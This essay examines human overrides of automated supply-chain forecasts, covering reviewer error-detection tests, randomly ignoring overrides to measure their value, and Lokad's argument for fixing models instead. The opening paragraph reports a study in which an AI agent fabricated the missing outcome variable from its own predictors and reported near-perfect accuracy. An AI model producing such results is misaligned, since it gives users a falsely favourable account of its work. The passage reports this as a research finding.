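The hardest errors to imitate are those that make the result look good. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up that outcome from the same variables it then used to predict it, so it reported near-perfect accuracy. Of the 15 submissions with a trained model, 11 contained this flaw. A planner may likewise approve a forecast because its reported error is very low.

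Companies also have to test whether reviewers leave good decisions alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, therefore used both 26 planted errors and 80 correct ratings. The 12 expert raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some of its scores.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. If a planner catches 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 27 to 73 percent. Hsu and colleagues caution that these measures need field validation, labour protections and safeguards against punishing staff. They also list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

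A company can learn whether overrides earn money by regularly ignoring a small random share of them, as the car-parts retailer and Zalando did in their trials. Suppose staff make 1,000 overrides a month, the company ignores 100, and profit per order varies with a standard deviation of €60. The estimated value of an override then has a margin of error of about €12 after one month and under €4 after a year. If overrides are worth €5 each, ignoring 100 of them costs €500 a month. The company would have to exempt safety overrides, such as those for product recalls, and the result wouldn't apply to them. But the result could help protect planners whose overrides are profitable but unpopular.

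### The case for correcting the model instead

The planning software company Lokad rejects much of this. In a broadcast from early 2026, its founder, Joannes Vermorel, argued that people who know how to run a supply chain profitably are a company's scarcest resource, and that overrides waste their time because a correction to next week's forecast is no longer useful a week later. He wants these experts to change the software that produces the forecasts, and to be able to do so within an hour. He says one line of code or one setting can then replace thousands of overrides.

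Vermorel also blames vendors. Many charge per user, so they gain when their software produces more forecasts for people to check. Lokad has an interest too, because it sells the alternative. One of its "supply chain scientists" maintains each client's calculations. Vermorel acknowledges this interest and tells listeners to assume he is "maximally biased".

When planners make the same change every week, the company should find out why and fix the model. Independent research supports part of this approach. The improved ordering method in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* came from store managers' repeated changes.

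But Vermorel goes further and says that every forecast override harms the company. The profit gain in the car-parts trial contradicts this. Vermorel could reply that changing the model would have raised profit more, which the trial didn't test. He also dismisses attempts to separate good overrides from bad ones, because he thinks vendors would turn any such category into new features and more work. That is a reason to be careful with vendors, but Zalando's ranking by predicted margin suggests a company can do some of the sorting itself.

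One-off events are the hardest test for Lokad's position. Vermorel accepts that no system can know about every snowstorm or blocked port, and that clients have to report such news. If overriding an order takes two minutes and changing the model takes an hour, changing the model saves time only when the event affects more than 30 orders. Changing the model is therefore faster for a snowstorm that affects 50 products in each of 200 shops, but overrides are faster when a burst water pipe closes the road outside one shop and affects 20 fresh products there.

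There may also be too little time to change the model before orders leave. If the planner hears about the road at half past four and orders leave at five, a change that takes an hour will come too late. A mistake in a hurried code change can spread to every shop instead of affecting one order, as a mistaken override would.

Vermorel estimates that only about one change to the model in ten turns out to be a lasting improvement. The other nine deal with temporary events, and someone has to remember to remove them. An override of next week's order expires by itself, which suits a temporary problem such as a road closure, but someone has to repeat it if the error recurs.
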